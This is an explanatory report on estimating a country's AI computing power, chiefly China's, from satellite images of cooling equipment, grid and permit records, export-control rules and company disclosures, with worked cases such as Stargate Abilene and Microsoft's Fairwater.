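# Estimating a Foreign Country's AI Computing Power from Satellite Images, Power Records and Trade Data

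## What is being estimated, and by whom

A country's AI computing power, or compute, is the combined capacity of the AI chips it can use. An AI chip is a processor built for training or running AI models, such as Nvidia's H100 or Huawei's Ascend 910C. Nobody publishes a complete register of these chips, so researchers, journalists and policy institutes estimate their number from evidence that anyone can find or buy: satellite images, power and permit records, customs data, company accounts, court cases and procurement notices. Most of this work concerns China, because the United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since 2022 and American officials want to know whether the restrictions work. American data centers leave a fuller public record, so analysts use them to test their methods.

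Companies install AI chips in servers, and put thousands of these servers in data centers. In *AI data centers*, the research group Epoch AI compares the power draw of these buildings to that of small cities and notes that the largest go from empty land to operation in under two years.

The chips do two kinds of work, training and inference. A training run is the continuous computation that produces a model. Thousands of chips process a large body of data for weeks or months, adjusting the model's internal numbers. Inference is running the finished model to answer users or do tasks. A developer can split inference into many small jobs and spread them over scattered or older chips. A large training run is much harder to spread out because its chips must constantly exchange results over a fast network to stay synchronized.

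Compute matters to outside observers because it limits what a developer can train and is hard to hide. A hundred thousand chips need a supplier, a building and a power line, whereas an algorithm can be sent abroad by email. *Where the Chips Fall*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes an American strategy that first blocked China's direct access to the chips that frontier AI needs, then its access to the tools for making them. A compute estimate puts an upper limit on the size of the training run a country could attempt, but two teams with equal compute can produce very unequal models.

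### Megawatts and H100-equivalents

Analysts often know a data center's electricity supply before they know anything about its chips. Epoch AI sorts the power used at a site into four nested levels. The first is the chips alone. The second is the servers, which add ordinary processors, storage and connections. The third is all IT equipment, which adds the switches between servers and the management machines. The fourth is the whole facility, which adds cooling, lighting and electrical losses.

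IT power is the electrical power a data center can supply to its computing equipment, excluding cooling and other building loads. Total facility power includes those loads. Peak PUE (for "power usage effectiveness") is the ratio between them:

peak PUE = total facility power capacity ÷ IT power capacity

In its *Methodology*, Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for giant cloud companies such as Google and Amazon, and 1.4 for everyone else, unless it has evidence for another value. A site with 100 megawatts of IT power would then need 120 or 140 megawatts in total. Mistaking a press release's 140 megawatts for IT power would overstate the site's IT power by 40%. Across 99 data centers that Epoch AI covers, IT power adds up to 15.7 gigawatts and total power to 20.4 gigawatts, a ratio of 1.3.

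Peak PUE differs from ordinary PUE, which is based on the energy a site used over some period. Ordinary PUE is usually lower because cooling works hardest on hot days; Google's averaged 1.09 in 2025. Capacity also differs from consumption. Epoch AI estimates that these data centers draw, on average, 60–80% of the power they could draw.

Chips differ so much in speed that a bare count of them says little. Most estimators convert to H100-equivalents (H100e), which express a chip's peak speed as a multiple of one Nvidia H100:

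H100e per chip = peak dense 8-bit operations per second ÷ (1.979 × 10¹⁵)

"8-bit" refers to the short numbers that most frontier training runs now use, according to Epoch AI. "Dense" means without sparsity, a shortcut in which the chip skips some of the zeros in a calculation. Nvidia's data sheet for the H100 lists 3.958 × 10¹⁵ operations per second with sparsity, and the divisor is half of that, 1.979 × 10¹⁵.

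The H20, a slower chip that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market, has a peak of about 0.296 × 10¹⁵ operations per second, so one H20 is 0.296 ÷ 1.979, or about 0.15 H100e. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an estimate from ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology, includes roughly 1.5 million H20s bought by Chinese customers, equivalent to about 224,000 H100e.

That conversion is fair for training but undervalues the H20 for inference. ChinaTalk points out that the H20's unusually fast memory arguably makes it better than an H100 at serving users. The same unit overvalues the H800, another chip for China, by counting it as a full H100 even though Nvidia had slowed its connections to other chips. Those connections matter when thousands of chips share one training run. The measure also leaves out software. ChinaTalk still uses it because it has no better alternative.

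### Four different quantities

"How much compute does China have?" can mean any of these:

- **Located:** chips physically inside the country, whoever owns them.
- **Owned:** chips that belong to the country's companies, wherever they stand.
- **Usable:** chips that the country's companies can use anywhere, including by rental over the internet (remote access).
- **Committed:** chips working on one particular training run.

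An invented Chinese developer, Beihe, shows how far these can drift apart. All figures are in H100e.

| Beihe's chips | Located in China | Owned | Usable | Committed to its training run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own data center, Inner Mongolia | 40,000 | 40,000 | 40,000 | 0 |
| Rented from a Chinese cloud company, Guizhou | 10,000 | 0 | 10,000 | 0 |
| Own servers in a leased hall, Malaysia | 0 | 20,000 | 20,000 | 0 |
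| Rented from a Singaporean cloud company, Malaysia | 0 | 0 | 50,000 | 30,000 |
| **Total** | **50,000** | **60,000** | **120,000** | **30,000** |

A satellite analyst who finds the Inner Mongolian site and measures it perfectly would estimate 40,000 chips. Beihe's accounts would include the cost of 60,000. Half of the chips Beihe can use appear only in private rental contracts. A newspaper could defensibly report "Beihe's compute" as 50,000, 60,000 or 120,000 chips. The training run, which most worries American officials, takes place entirely in Malaysia on chips that Beihe doesn't own.

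National totals have the same problem. If one analyst counts the chips located in Malaysia and another counts the chips usable by Chinese companies, Beihe's 70,000 chips in Malaysia appear in both totals, so adding the totals counts those chips twice. ChinaTalk's headline figure of about 2.8 million H100e is an estimate of usable compute, which includes chips inside China and chips that Chinese companies can access abroad, so it is not comparable with a figure for chips in China alone. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), a study of a large database of such systems, also cautions that a machine's location does not establish who uses it. Epoch AI acknowledges that even a perfect analysis of a building sometimes leaves its user unknown, because deals between AI companies and data center owners are often secret.

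### American controls and Chinese limits

US export rules largely determine which chips an analyst should expect to find in China, and from which years. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, is in charge of these rules.

In October 2022 BIS restricted exports to China of chips that exceeded limits on both arithmetic speed and connection speed. This cut off the A100, Nvidia's standard AI chip at the time. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which had roughly the same arithmetic speed as the A100 and H100 but slower connections. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese customers bought nearly 240,000 A800s and H800s in about a year.

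BIS closed that route in October 2023. As Rhodium Group's *All In* explains, the revised rule used a chip's total processing performance (TPP) and its performance relative to its physical size. TPP is the chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. A chip needed a licence, which BIS would presumptively refuse, if its TPP was 4,800 or more, or if its TPP was above 1,600 and its performance was high enough for its size. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, so the 4,800 threshold is roughly 0.3 H100e. Nvidia designed the H20 so that it met neither condition.

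In April 2025, the US government told Nvidia that the H20 would also need a licence, according to Caixin Global (2025). Three months later Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said deliveries would resume after an agreement with the Trump administration.

A larger loosening followed on December 8, 2025, when President Trump announced that approved Chinese customers could buy the H200, which matches the H100 in 8-bit arithmetic and has better memory. BIS issued the rule in January 2026, replacing near-automatic refusal with case-by-case review for the H200 and similar chips (*Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China*, 2026). Sellers had to show, among other things, that the exports would not reduce supply to American customers. By May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved shipments of 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese companies,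 according to a House Foreign Affairs Committee count reported in AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026).

Few of those chips seem to have reached the mainland, because Beijing restricted imports. Chinese authorities wanted companies to rely on domestic processors, especially for inference, and approved imports of foreign chips case by case. James (2026) reported in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that most of each company's American-licensed allowance, which he understood to be up to 100,000 chips, had to stay outside the mainland. In early November, a Reuters story published by AsiaOne as *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026) reported that about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong. Several large internet companies had each obtained about 10,000.

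These numbers rest on anonymous sources. If they are roughly right, the stockpile equals more than a fifth of ChinaTalk's total for everything Chinese companies can use. That total excludes pending H200 orders. Whether the chips are "in China" depends on whose rules you use. American export law treats Hong Kong as part of China, and Beijing had not yet let the chips into the mainland. An analyst working from American licences would count 879,000 chips, but one looking for chips in use in mainland data centers would find perhaps a few tens of thousands.

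Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said on November 17, 2026 that the company was no longer shipping the licensed chips to China and had no current plans to resume. Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) gives the sales for the preceding quarter as $2.4 billion.

Two days later a new BIS rule aimed at rented computing took effect. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a guide by the law firm Morrison Foerster, explains the main provision. Anyone who exports or transfers advanced chips, anywhere in the world, now needs a licence if they know the chips will go into a data center that provides more than 12 million TPP to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries. That threshold is the capacity of about 760 H100s. Data centers that already served such customers above that level got 90 days to obtain a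 licence. The rule also requires licences for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for many American-owned buyers. ABC News's *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reports that BIS considers those countries to have a higher than normal risk of diversion, which means redirecting chips from their declared buyer or destination to another in breach of the controls.

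The older rules mainly governed where chips went. This one extended American law to the chips Chinese companies use abroad, and would cover the 50,000 that Beihe rents from the Singaporean company. Congress may go further. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that on December 3 the last senator whose consent was needed agreed to attach three chip bills to the annual defence bill. One of them, not yet law at the time, would bar sales to China of chips in the class of Nvidia's Blackwell, the generation after the H200, for at least 18 months.

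### The estimators and the users of their estimates

Epoch AI publishes the most extensive open data. It estimates that its database of AI data centers, most of them American, covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity on December 3, 2026, with a 90% interval of 30% to 79%. For many sites, it infers power from the cooling equipment visible in satellite images. Its work on China, listed in *Geopolitics of AI*, includes a database of chip imports drawn from customs records, a report on smuggling and a study of Huawei's data center at Horinger in Inner Mongolia.

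At ChinaTalk, one writer added up chips from every source of supply, while another worked backwards from the computing that Chinese models would need. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, produced an early estimate of chip smuggling, and ChinaTalk borrowed its approach. C4ADS, a Washington nonprofit, traces illicit networks through trade and corporate records.

The Federation of American Scientists, which has long experience with satellite images of nuclear sites, examined one data center in the United Arab Emirates and one in Memphis for *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*. It found that company announcements did not always match the activity on the ground. The report also cites the researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who argued in late 2024 that images reveal little about the number of chips, their type or their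 power use. The Federation's author accepts that satellites cannot show chips indoors, but defends using imagery to check construction and make broad estimates of capacity.

SemiAnalysis, a chip industry research firm, sells its data center model to companies, so outsiders cannot check it. News organisations such as Reuters and the *Financial Times* report the prices, contract terms and insider accounts that records and images lack.

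These groups rely a good deal on one another's work. ChinaTalk takes its unit and many of its sales figures from Epoch AI, and the Federation's author worked on Epoch AI's data center project and built on its data. Two published estimates may agree because they share an input, which is worth checking before treating the agreement as confirmation.

Different decisions call for different quantities. Someone planning a power grid can work from megawatts alone. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) lists investors and policymakers among its intended readers. An official judging whether export controls hold China back needs usable compute, including the rented part. ChinaTalk's author found that part the hardest to estimate, and wants Washington to make cloud companies identify their customers. The Federation is also considering future international agreements on AI, which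 satellite images could help verify. If such an agreement limited the size of training runs, inspectors would need the committed quantity, but a building looks much the same from above whether its chips are training a model or answering users.

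## Power capacity seen in satellite images

After finding a data center, an analyst can roughly estimate how much power it can handle from the amount of cooling equipment, because practically all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat. Satellite images usually show this equipment, though they can't show the chips inside.

### Finding and recognising a site

Satellite images seldom provide the first lead on a data center. Epoch AI starts with company announcements, news stories, commercial databases and social media posts, then looks for the site in satellite images. Its researchers learned from the *New York Times* about new Amazon data centers in Mississippi, some of them in Madison County. They searched the county in Google Earth and found a large patch of freshly cleared land. The buildings there resembled an Amazon data center they had already identified in Indiana, which confirmed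 that the site was Amazon's. Epoch AI's *Amazon Madison Mega Site* dates the start of land clearing to October 2023 and puts the first five buildings at 284 megawatts of IT power. Searching for one data center can also reveal others nearby. While looking for part of Meta's Prometheus data center in an Ohio business park, the same researchers found Amazon and Microsoft sites they had not known about.

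For wide searches, analysts use free images from the European satellite Sentinel-2. Each pixel covers ground ten metres across, so a hall 300 metres long is about 30 pixels long in the image. These images can show bare earth or a new roof, but not a cooling unit. To count cooling units and their fans, Epoch AI buys images from companies such as Vantor and Airbus, with pixels of 30 centimetres or less. A recent high-resolution image can cost from hundreds to several thousand dollars, according to the Federation of American Scientists, so researchers have good reason to narrow the search before they buy.

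The Federation of American Scientists' *A Guide to Satellite Imagery Analysis for the Nuclear Age* divides the work into four steps: establishing context, collecting images, analysing them and drawing conclusions. The first step is especially important for data centers because the buildings are plain. According to the Federation's data center report, an analyst is unlikely to be able to pick one out without already knowing where to look, so a site that nobody has written about may stay unknown.

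A large flat-roofed building could just as easily be a warehouse or a factory as a data center. Epoch AI identifies an AI data center by its combination of cooling equipment, backup generators and a substation. The Federation's author judges a building to be a warehouse if it has only trucks and loading bays around its edge.

Modern AI servers produce so much heat that the cooling equipment extends outside the building, onto the roof or the ground alongside. It appears as rectangular units with fans on top, which sometimes look like dark holes. Cooling towers, which evaporate water to remove heat, have a few very large fans in a row. Air-cooled chillers have many small fans in a grid; the chillers at OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, have 24 each. According to the Federation's analysis, chiller fans generally become distinct only in images with a resolution finer than 30 centimetres.

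Backup generators are thinner rectangles, evenly spaced along the wall of the hall. They have no fans, which helps distinguish them from chillers, and their exhaust stacks may be visible.

The substation connects the site to the grid. In the United States it is usually an open grey slab covered with transformers, steel frames and cables. In China a plain rectangular building often encloses it and only the outgoing cables are visible, so analysts used to American sites can fail to recognize it. The Federation's author also found indoor substations in the United Arab Emirates, perhaps because of the heat. A substation beside a data center may also serve other customers.

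Even all three features together don't prove that a building holds AI chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), a survey of ways to check compliance with possible treaties, judges that satellite images are unlikely to separate AI data centers from other data centers. The amount of cooling can help, since modern AI servers tend to use more than ten times as much power in the same space as the industry average. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (2026), Cottier and Bye used cooling to exclude a group of buildings that looked nearly identical to their neighbours but had far fewer cooling towers.

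A substation can give a first estimate of a site's power capacity. At xAI's Colossus data center in Memphis, the local utility published an image labelling one planned substation as 150 megawatts. The Federation's analysis identified another substation of about the same size and inferred a similar capacity, which agrees with the utility's announcement that xAI would receive an additional 150 megawatts. But this inference relied on the utility's label for a very similar substation nearby. At a Chinese site with an enclosed substation, an analyst would have no such label and couldn't see the transformers.

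Repeated images also let an analyst check a builder's claims. The Federation's other case study is the Ajman data center in the United Arab Emirates, where the developer Khazna planned 20 halls of 5 megawatts each. Khazna announced on October 15, 2024 that it had broken ground, and a Sentinel-2 image from the day before shows a perimeter and disturbed earth. On April 21, 2025 it reported that the steel structures were complete, which doesn't fit the images well. The foundations were unfinished on April 3, and in late August some foundation was still bare at the eastern end of the main building. The Federation's author allows that Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures". The company also changed its schedule, from operation by the third quarter of 2025 to completion of an "initial project phase" in December 2026. An estimate that counted the announced 100 megawatts as operating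 in autumn 2025 would have included a data center still under construction.

The Federation's author suggests that images of the floor taken before the roof goes on may also show how many rows of server racks the hall will hold, which would give a separate estimate of its capacity.

### From fans to megawatts

Epoch AI's cooling model converts what an analyst can measure from above into IT power. The analyst first identifies the type of cooling, because a cooling tower and a chiller of the same size remove different amounts of heat. Next come the measurements: the number of units, the fans on each, the diameter of the fans and the floor space each unit takes up. A regression, which is a formula fitted to known examples, then predicts how much heat one unit can remove. Epoch AI fitted it to manufacturers' specifications for hundreds of cooling products. The rest is arithmetic:

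IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of cooling units ÷ cooling overhead

A data center's cooling equipment removes heat from power supplies and lighting as well as from the IT equipment, so total cooling capacity falls between IT power and total facility power.

Google's data center in Omaha, Nebraska, shows the method at work. In an aerial image of one building, Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. It gives the model's output as 210.5 megawatts of cooling, and compares this with a permit document that lists a water flow of 144,480 gallons per minute. By industry convention, 3 gallons per minute make one cooling tower ton, and one such ton is 15,000 BTU per hour, or 4,396 watts:

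144,480 gallons per minute ÷ 3 = 48,160 cooling tower tons

48,160 tons × 4,396 watts ≈ 211.7 megawatts

The two figures differ by less than 1%. However, the draft permit from the Nebraska Department of Environment and Energy (2025) gives 144,480 gallons per minute as the total for 14 towers, seven at each of two buildings. Each tower has two cells, each with a flow of 5,160 gallons per minute. Seven towers would account for only half the total flow, or 72,240 gallons per minute, which converts to about 106 megawatts.

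Either the model's 210.5 megawatts of cooling covers both buildings and Epoch AI's caption is careless, or the model's figure for one building is twice what the permit supports. The first seems more likely. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* lists 79 megawatts of IT power for each building, or 158 megawatts together. With the peak PUE of 1.2 that Epoch AI normally assumes for Google, 210.5 megawatts of cooling would support between 175 and 210 megawatts of IT power, which is somewhat above 158 but far above 79. Spare cooling towers could explain the remaining difference.

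The permit is also an imprecise check because it limits the flow of water, and converting that flow to megawatts requires assuming that the water cools by 10°F (about 5.6°C) on each pass. Towers that cool the water further remove more heat with the same flow. This is one reason why fans and floor space don't determine a unit's capacity. Epoch AI warns that, judging by the specifications, the true capacity could be as much as twice or as little as half its model's estimate, depending on how the operator runs the equipment.

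It hasn't seen errors that large in practice. It obtained the actual cooling capacity of two sites and calls its estimates for them near-perfect. For other sites where it had a reference value, such as IT power calculated from a known number of chips, the model's predictions were between 77% and 118% of that value.

According to a footnote, the largest error was higher before Epoch AI tuned the model using the reference data and theoretical considerations. The range of 77% to 118% therefore describes how well the model fits sites whose data was used to tune it, and the model could be less accurate on new sites. Some of the reference values are also estimates, so matching them doesn't guarantee matching the real power capacity. A stricter test would be to publish an estimate for a new site before obtaining the true figure.

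The comparison still has some value despite the tuning. The regression is based on product specifications unrelated to the reference sites, so the model could not have just reproduced the reference values. For a site without documents, however, Epoch AI's more cautious figure is better. It gives an estimate of IT power an 80% chance of being within a factor of 1.4 of the actual value. For an estimate of 100 megawatts, that range is about 71 to 140 megawatts. Epoch AI called the margins "surprisingly narrow" when it launched the database in November 2025. They are narrow for a method based on satellite images, but too wide for a planner who needs to know whether a site has 80 or 130 megawatts.

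Even these odds may be too optimistic for sites in China. Reference values tend to come from places where companies and regulators publish a lot, and Chinese operators may buy different equipment or install more spare units. Even for Colossus, a well-known American site with both cooling towers and air-cooled chillers, Epoch AI's calculations of capacity ranged from roughly 200 to 500 megawatts, according to the Federation, compared with a published figure of 300.

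### Fairwater and Amazon's buildings

The worst error Epoch AI describes came from misidentifying the type of cooling. At Microsoft's Fairwater data center in Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin, the researchers mistook the fans beside one building for cooling towers. Their model estimated 1.5 gigawatts, which they recognised as unrealistic for a building of that size. They later learned that the machines were air-cooled condensers.

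Dry coolers are easy to mistake for cooling towers in satellite images. Data Center Frontier's *Inside Microsoft's Global AI Infrastructure* describes 172 fans at Fairwater, each twenty feet (about 6.1 metres) across, that blow air over large metal fins. These fans are slightly larger than those on Omaha's cooling towers, but they remove much less heat because Fairwater's water circulates in a sealed loop and doesn't evaporate.

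The Fairwater figures give some support to the reading that 210.5 megawatts covers both Omaha buildings. Fairwater's 1.5 gigawatts works out to about 8.7 megawatts for each of its 172 fans, and the Omaha permit implies about 7.6 megawatts for each of its slightly smaller fans. If the model had assigned 15 megawatts to each Omaha fan, as the caption implies, the same formula would have given Fairwater more than 2.5 gigawatts. The comparison is only rough because Epoch AI has tuned the model over time.

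Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin* now puts the first building's IT power at 369 megawatts, about a quarter of the original reading. It lists satellite images, company disclosures, regulatory filings and information about chips as its basis, but not the cooling model. SynMax's *Thermal Confirms Load at Microsoft's Fairwater MKE04* (2026) gives a much lower capacity for the first facility, 114 megawatts across two halls, and doesn't show how it got that figure. The two firms may be counting different things, but outsiders can't easily check.

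Projections for the rest of the site have also changed. Epoch AI's *Microsoft’s Fairwater data center will use more power than Los Angeles* (2025) projected that four buildings would consume 3.3 gigawatts by late 2027, but called its Fairwater figures more speculative than its others. By May 2026, Microsoft was preparing the ground for nine more buildings with a new design. Epoch AI now expects the site to have eleven buildings with 2.3 gigawatts of IT power in 2028.

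The error in the Fairwater estimate was large enough to look absurd, and Microsoft had disclosed enough to correct it. A fourfold error at a smaller building might look plausible. Epoch AI sometimes uses drone footage to identify the exact type of cooling, but a foreign researcher is very unlikely to fly a drone over a Chinese data center.

Amazon's standard buildings pose a different problem because they have no obvious fans outside. Amazon cools them directly with air, a design that Epoch AI's cooling model doesn't cover. Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* describes an Indiana site with 1,037 megawatts of IT power, the second-largest in Epoch AI's list, and gives its cooling type as "Unknown". Epoch AI estimates the site's capacity from air permits and the backup generators they list. It uses satellite images mainly to work out dates from the progress of roofs and generators.

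New Carlisle passed a gigawatt by using 18 buildings without external cooling. Epoch AI expects such buildings to become less practical as operators pack more power into the same space. That may be true of individual buildings, but an operator can still add capacity by adding more of them. If a Chinese operator used a similar design and published no permits, an analyst could count the buildings and generators but would have no cooling equipment to measure.

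### Signs that a building is running

The evidence so far concerns what a building could support, but satellite images can also show a sign that it is running. Many satellite cameras record red, green and blue light at slightly different moments, so a moving object appears in a different place in each colour. *Detection of Moving Objects in Earth Observation Satellite Images* (2024) shows an aeroplane at San Diego's airport as three separate coloured copies. The distance between the copies depends on the object's speed and the delay between colours, so slow boats in the same image have only coloured edges. Turning fan blades on a cooling unit leave coloured patches, which Cottier and Bye call "ghosts", while stationary fans leave none.

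The coloured patches prove that a fan was turning when the satellite passed, but they don't show its speed or the load on the servers. The number of fans with patches also matters. Epoch AI's *Meta Eagle Mountain* treats colour on many fans, together with cars at the entrances, as strong evidence that two buildings are operational, and puts the site's capacity at 133 megawatts. Epoch AI's *Meta Huntsville* reports colour on a few fans on one building, but construction equipment remains next door, and it still puts the site's capacity at zero. That caution seems sensible, since engineers presumably test fans before they switch on the servers.

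Water vapour above a cooling tower is another sign that the tower is removing heat. The absence of a plume is less informative, because plumes can be invisible in warm, dry air and sealed systems such as Fairwater's don't produce them. Parked cars are weaker evidence. Epoch AI uses them to support other signs, while the Federation's author considers vehicles alone insignificant because they show only that staff are probably on site.

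When an image offers none of these signs, Epoch AI often judges whether a building is running by the time since its roof went on. At New Carlisle, its rule of thumb is that a building starts running five months after roofing. It estimated that the first seven buildings there started in June 2025. That October, the head of Amazon's cloud business said about 500,000 chips were already running in Indiana, a number Epoch AI considers a good fit with seven buildings. Fairwater took longer to start. Its cooling and generators looked complete from above in September 2025, but Microsoft said the building became operational in April 2026.

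These dates can greatly change a site's estimate. Epoch AI assumed that Omaha's third building started operating on June 30, 2026, because an image from mid-May showed only minor work left. That assumption alone raised the site's estimated compute from 88,000 to 199,000 H100e.

Thermal cameras can provide more direct evidence that a data center is operating. SynMax, which sells site monitoring to investors and other clients, flew one over Fairwater on a drone on August 20, 2026. In the lower part of the cooling array, the coils were clearly warmer than the fans, while the upper rows were close to air temperature. SynMax concluded that the hall was running at partial or rising load, two months after Microsoft had announced that the facility was fully operational. A month before that flight, SynMax had found a hall in Muskogee giving off heat along the full length of its cooling equipment when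 it was supposedly still under construction (*Muskogee's first data hall is already live*, 2026).

On the Fairwater flight, a second hall gave no strong signal because its cooling units are on its sides and present no large warm surface to a camera overhead. The midday sun had also heated the roofs and concrete, reducing their contrast with the working machinery. SynMax could describe the load as partial but gave no figure in megawatts.

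The thermal camera would have to be on a satellite to observe China. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* considers this feasible within a year, and suggests looking for buildings that stay within a narrow temperature range all day because their chips never stop. In December 2025, SatVu, a British thermal imaging company, released an image of a data center in Rockdale, Texas, with a resolution of 3.5 metres (SatVu, 2025). The image shows the heat of individual rooftop chillers and transformers, according to *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center*. The image was old, and the camera on the satellite that took it had since failed, according to Payload's *SatVu Plans to Target Data Center Market with HotSat-2*. SatVu launched a replacement satellite on March 30, 2026.

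Rockdale is a bitcoin mine, but its chillers and transformers give off heat like those of an AI data center. A thermal image can therefore help show that a building is operating, but not what kind of computing it does.

Some operators also burn gas on or near the site, which produces pollution that satellites can measure. *Quantifying AI data center nitrogen oxide (NOx) emissions from space* (2026) used TEMPO, a NASA satellite instrument, to track pollution from the gas plant that powers Colossus 2, xAI's larger data center in Memphis. The plant is about 1.5 kilometres from the data center, in Mississippi. TEMPO measured rising emissions as the plant increased its output, eventually reaching levels far above those expected from its permit. TEMPO takes hourly readings across the contiguous United States, but each reading covers an area of about 2 by 4.5 kilometres, so the method works best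 for a large plant with few other polluters nearby. If a data center runs on grid power, the emissions occur at distant power stations that also serve many other customers.

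## Power capacity in grid, permit and energy records

Official records often state a data center's power in megawatts, so an analyst with the right document doesn't have to estimate it from the cooling fans in satellite images. It is harder to tell which kind of power the figure refers to. It could be planned (what a developer hopes to use), permitted (what a regulator allows), installed (what the equipment on site can handle) or consumed (what the site actually draws). These figures can differ severalfold at a single site.

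### What each record states

A grid connection request is a developer's application to draw a certain amount of power from the grid. It is weak evidence that anything will be built. Data Center Frontier's *ERCOT Puts Texas AI Megawatts to the Test* explains that a project can have land and a connection request but still lack financing or a customer. ERCOT, which runs most of the Texas grid, had requests from large customers totalling 445.8 gigawatts in April 2026. ERCOT (2026) reported that applicants had submitted no engineering studies for 321 gigawatts of that, and that only 5.9 gigawatts was operating. By August the requests had reached an estimated 474 gigawatts (Walton, 2026, *Facing an estimated 474 GW of interconnection requests, Texas hits pause*). By comparison, ERCOT's record demand for June from all customers was 82.8 gigawatts.

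Approval to switch on is much better evidence of consumption than a request, but it still overstates it. By June ERCOT had approved 8,926 megawatts. ERCOT (2026) added up each approved customer's highest draw that month and got 3,966 megawatts, 44% of the approved amount. The customers didn't all peak at once, so their combined draw at any moment was probably lower. Requested capacity was more than a hundred times consumption.

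Grid operators and utilities also announce large new loads that they expect to supply. MISO, the grid operator for much of the central United States, reported such loads in 2024, and Epoch AI found that many were large data centers. These notices are usually firmer than a developer's request because someone has to plan the supply, but they still describe future loads. Tax agreements, in which a developer promises to build something in return for lower taxes, also describe future projects. Epoch AI used one to research Crusoe's Goodnight data center.

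A substation's rating is the most power it can deliver. Once the substation is running, the rating counts as installed capacity, but it measures how much power the grid can supply rather than how much the computers need. Adding up the transformers' capacities can overstate the rating because some may be spares. The larger substation at the Stargate data center in Abilene, Texas, includes a working spare, according to *Abilene Data Center Development*, an account by Mortenson, the contractor that built the substation.

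Air-quality permits cover generators and gas turbines because these machines pollute. The application often gives the number of units and the capacity of each, and sometimes includes blueprints. The public summary may omit these details. *Plain Language Summary for New Source Review (NSR) Initial Application*, from the Texas environmental regulator TCEQ, describes a planned expansion of power generation at Abilene. It lists tons of each pollutant but not the generating capacity.

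It would be risky to estimate a data center's power capacity from the emissions listed in its air permit, because those figures may reflect a regulatory threshold more than the data center's size. Floodlight's *This permit, common for dry cleaners, is now being used* identified 38 data centers in Texas that had obtained minor air permits since 2024. More than half had estimated their nitrogen oxide emissions at just under the level that would trigger a fuller review. One, near San Antonio, had permission to emit 99.8 tons a year, where the threshold was 100.

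### Stargate Abilene

Abilene is a good test because many organisations have published figures for it. Crusoe developed the eight buildings, Oracle owns the chips and OpenAI uses them. Epoch AI had six sources for each building's total power capacity. Their values ranged from 139 to 190 megawatts, and Epoch AI chose 147 as the most trustworthy and consistent. Its *Methodology* gives the range but not the six values, some of which can be reconstructed from public figures.

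The developer's plan comes from Crusoe (2025) and the substation ratings from Mortenson. Constellation Research's *Oracle Q1 strong and so is capital expenditures* quotes what Oracle said in September 2026 about the buildings it had delivered. Global Energy Monitor's *Longhorn Data Center power station* takes the on-site gas plant's capacity from permit files.

| Source | Published figure | Per building | What it measures |
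|---|---|---|---|
| Crusoe | 1,200 MW for eight buildings | 150 MW | Planned total power |
| Mortenson | Substations of 200 MW and 1,000 MW | 150 MW | Installed grid supply |
| Oracle | 618 MW for six buildings | 103 MW | Installed IT power |
| Global Energy Monitor | 360.5 MW gas plant | 45 MW | Installed generation |

Oracle's figure of 103 megawatts looks too low because it covers only IT power. At Epoch AI's usual peak PUE of 1.4, the building would need 144 megawatts in total. The chosen value of 147 megawatts implies a peak PUE of 1.43. Eight such buildings would need 1,176 megawatts, within 2% of Crusoe's plan.

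Mixing IT power with total power would also make the campus look less complete than it is. Oracle's 618 megawatts of IT power is just over half of Crusoe's 1,200 megawatts of total power. Oracle described the 618 megawatts as 75% of the campus's full capacity because it was comparing them with the 824 megawatts of IT power at the full campus. Other Stargate sites have the same problem. The developer of the site in Shackelford County, Texas, reports 1.4 gigawatts of IT power, which Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) converts to about 2 gigawatts of total power.

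Much of the close agreement at Abilene probably comes from estimates that share one design, so it is weaker evidence than agreement between independent estimates would be. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* observes that Oracle's figure of 618 megawatts is exactly six times the 103 megawatts per building that Crusoe had reported earlier. Oracle may have multiplied Crusoe's figure instead of measuring anything. An estimate based on the number of chips also starts from a Crusoe figure, 50,000 chips per building. The substations are only partly independent evidence. They show that the power supply exists, but engineers presumably sized them for the 1.2-gigawatt grid connection in Crusoe's announcement.

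The chillers are the best independent check because Epoch AI can count them in overhead images without relying on Crusoe's statements. But Epoch AI's cooling model is much less precise than the company figures, and if Epoch AI tuned it on Abilene, the check isn't fully independent either.

I would still trust 147 over 190.

 Eight buildings at 190 megawatts would need 1,520 megawatts, far more than the grid connection can supply.

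Getting a building's start date wrong also causes errors. In mid-April 2026 Epoch AI put Abilene's operating capacity at 0.6 gigawatts, counting four buildings. Five days later Oracle posted that 200 megawatts was operational, which fits the IT power of only two. Epoch AI now dates the start of the other two to late May. Both had looked complete from above in March, and one was due by then according to a regulatory filing. The current total of 824 megawatts also depends on an inferred date, since Oracle hadn't said when it would deliver the last two buildings.

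Power consumption is even harder to establish, because a data center can go offline while its installed capacity stays the same. Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More* cites reporting by The Information that equipment problems took the Abilene site offline for days at a time during its first winter.

### Why backup generators are a weaker guide

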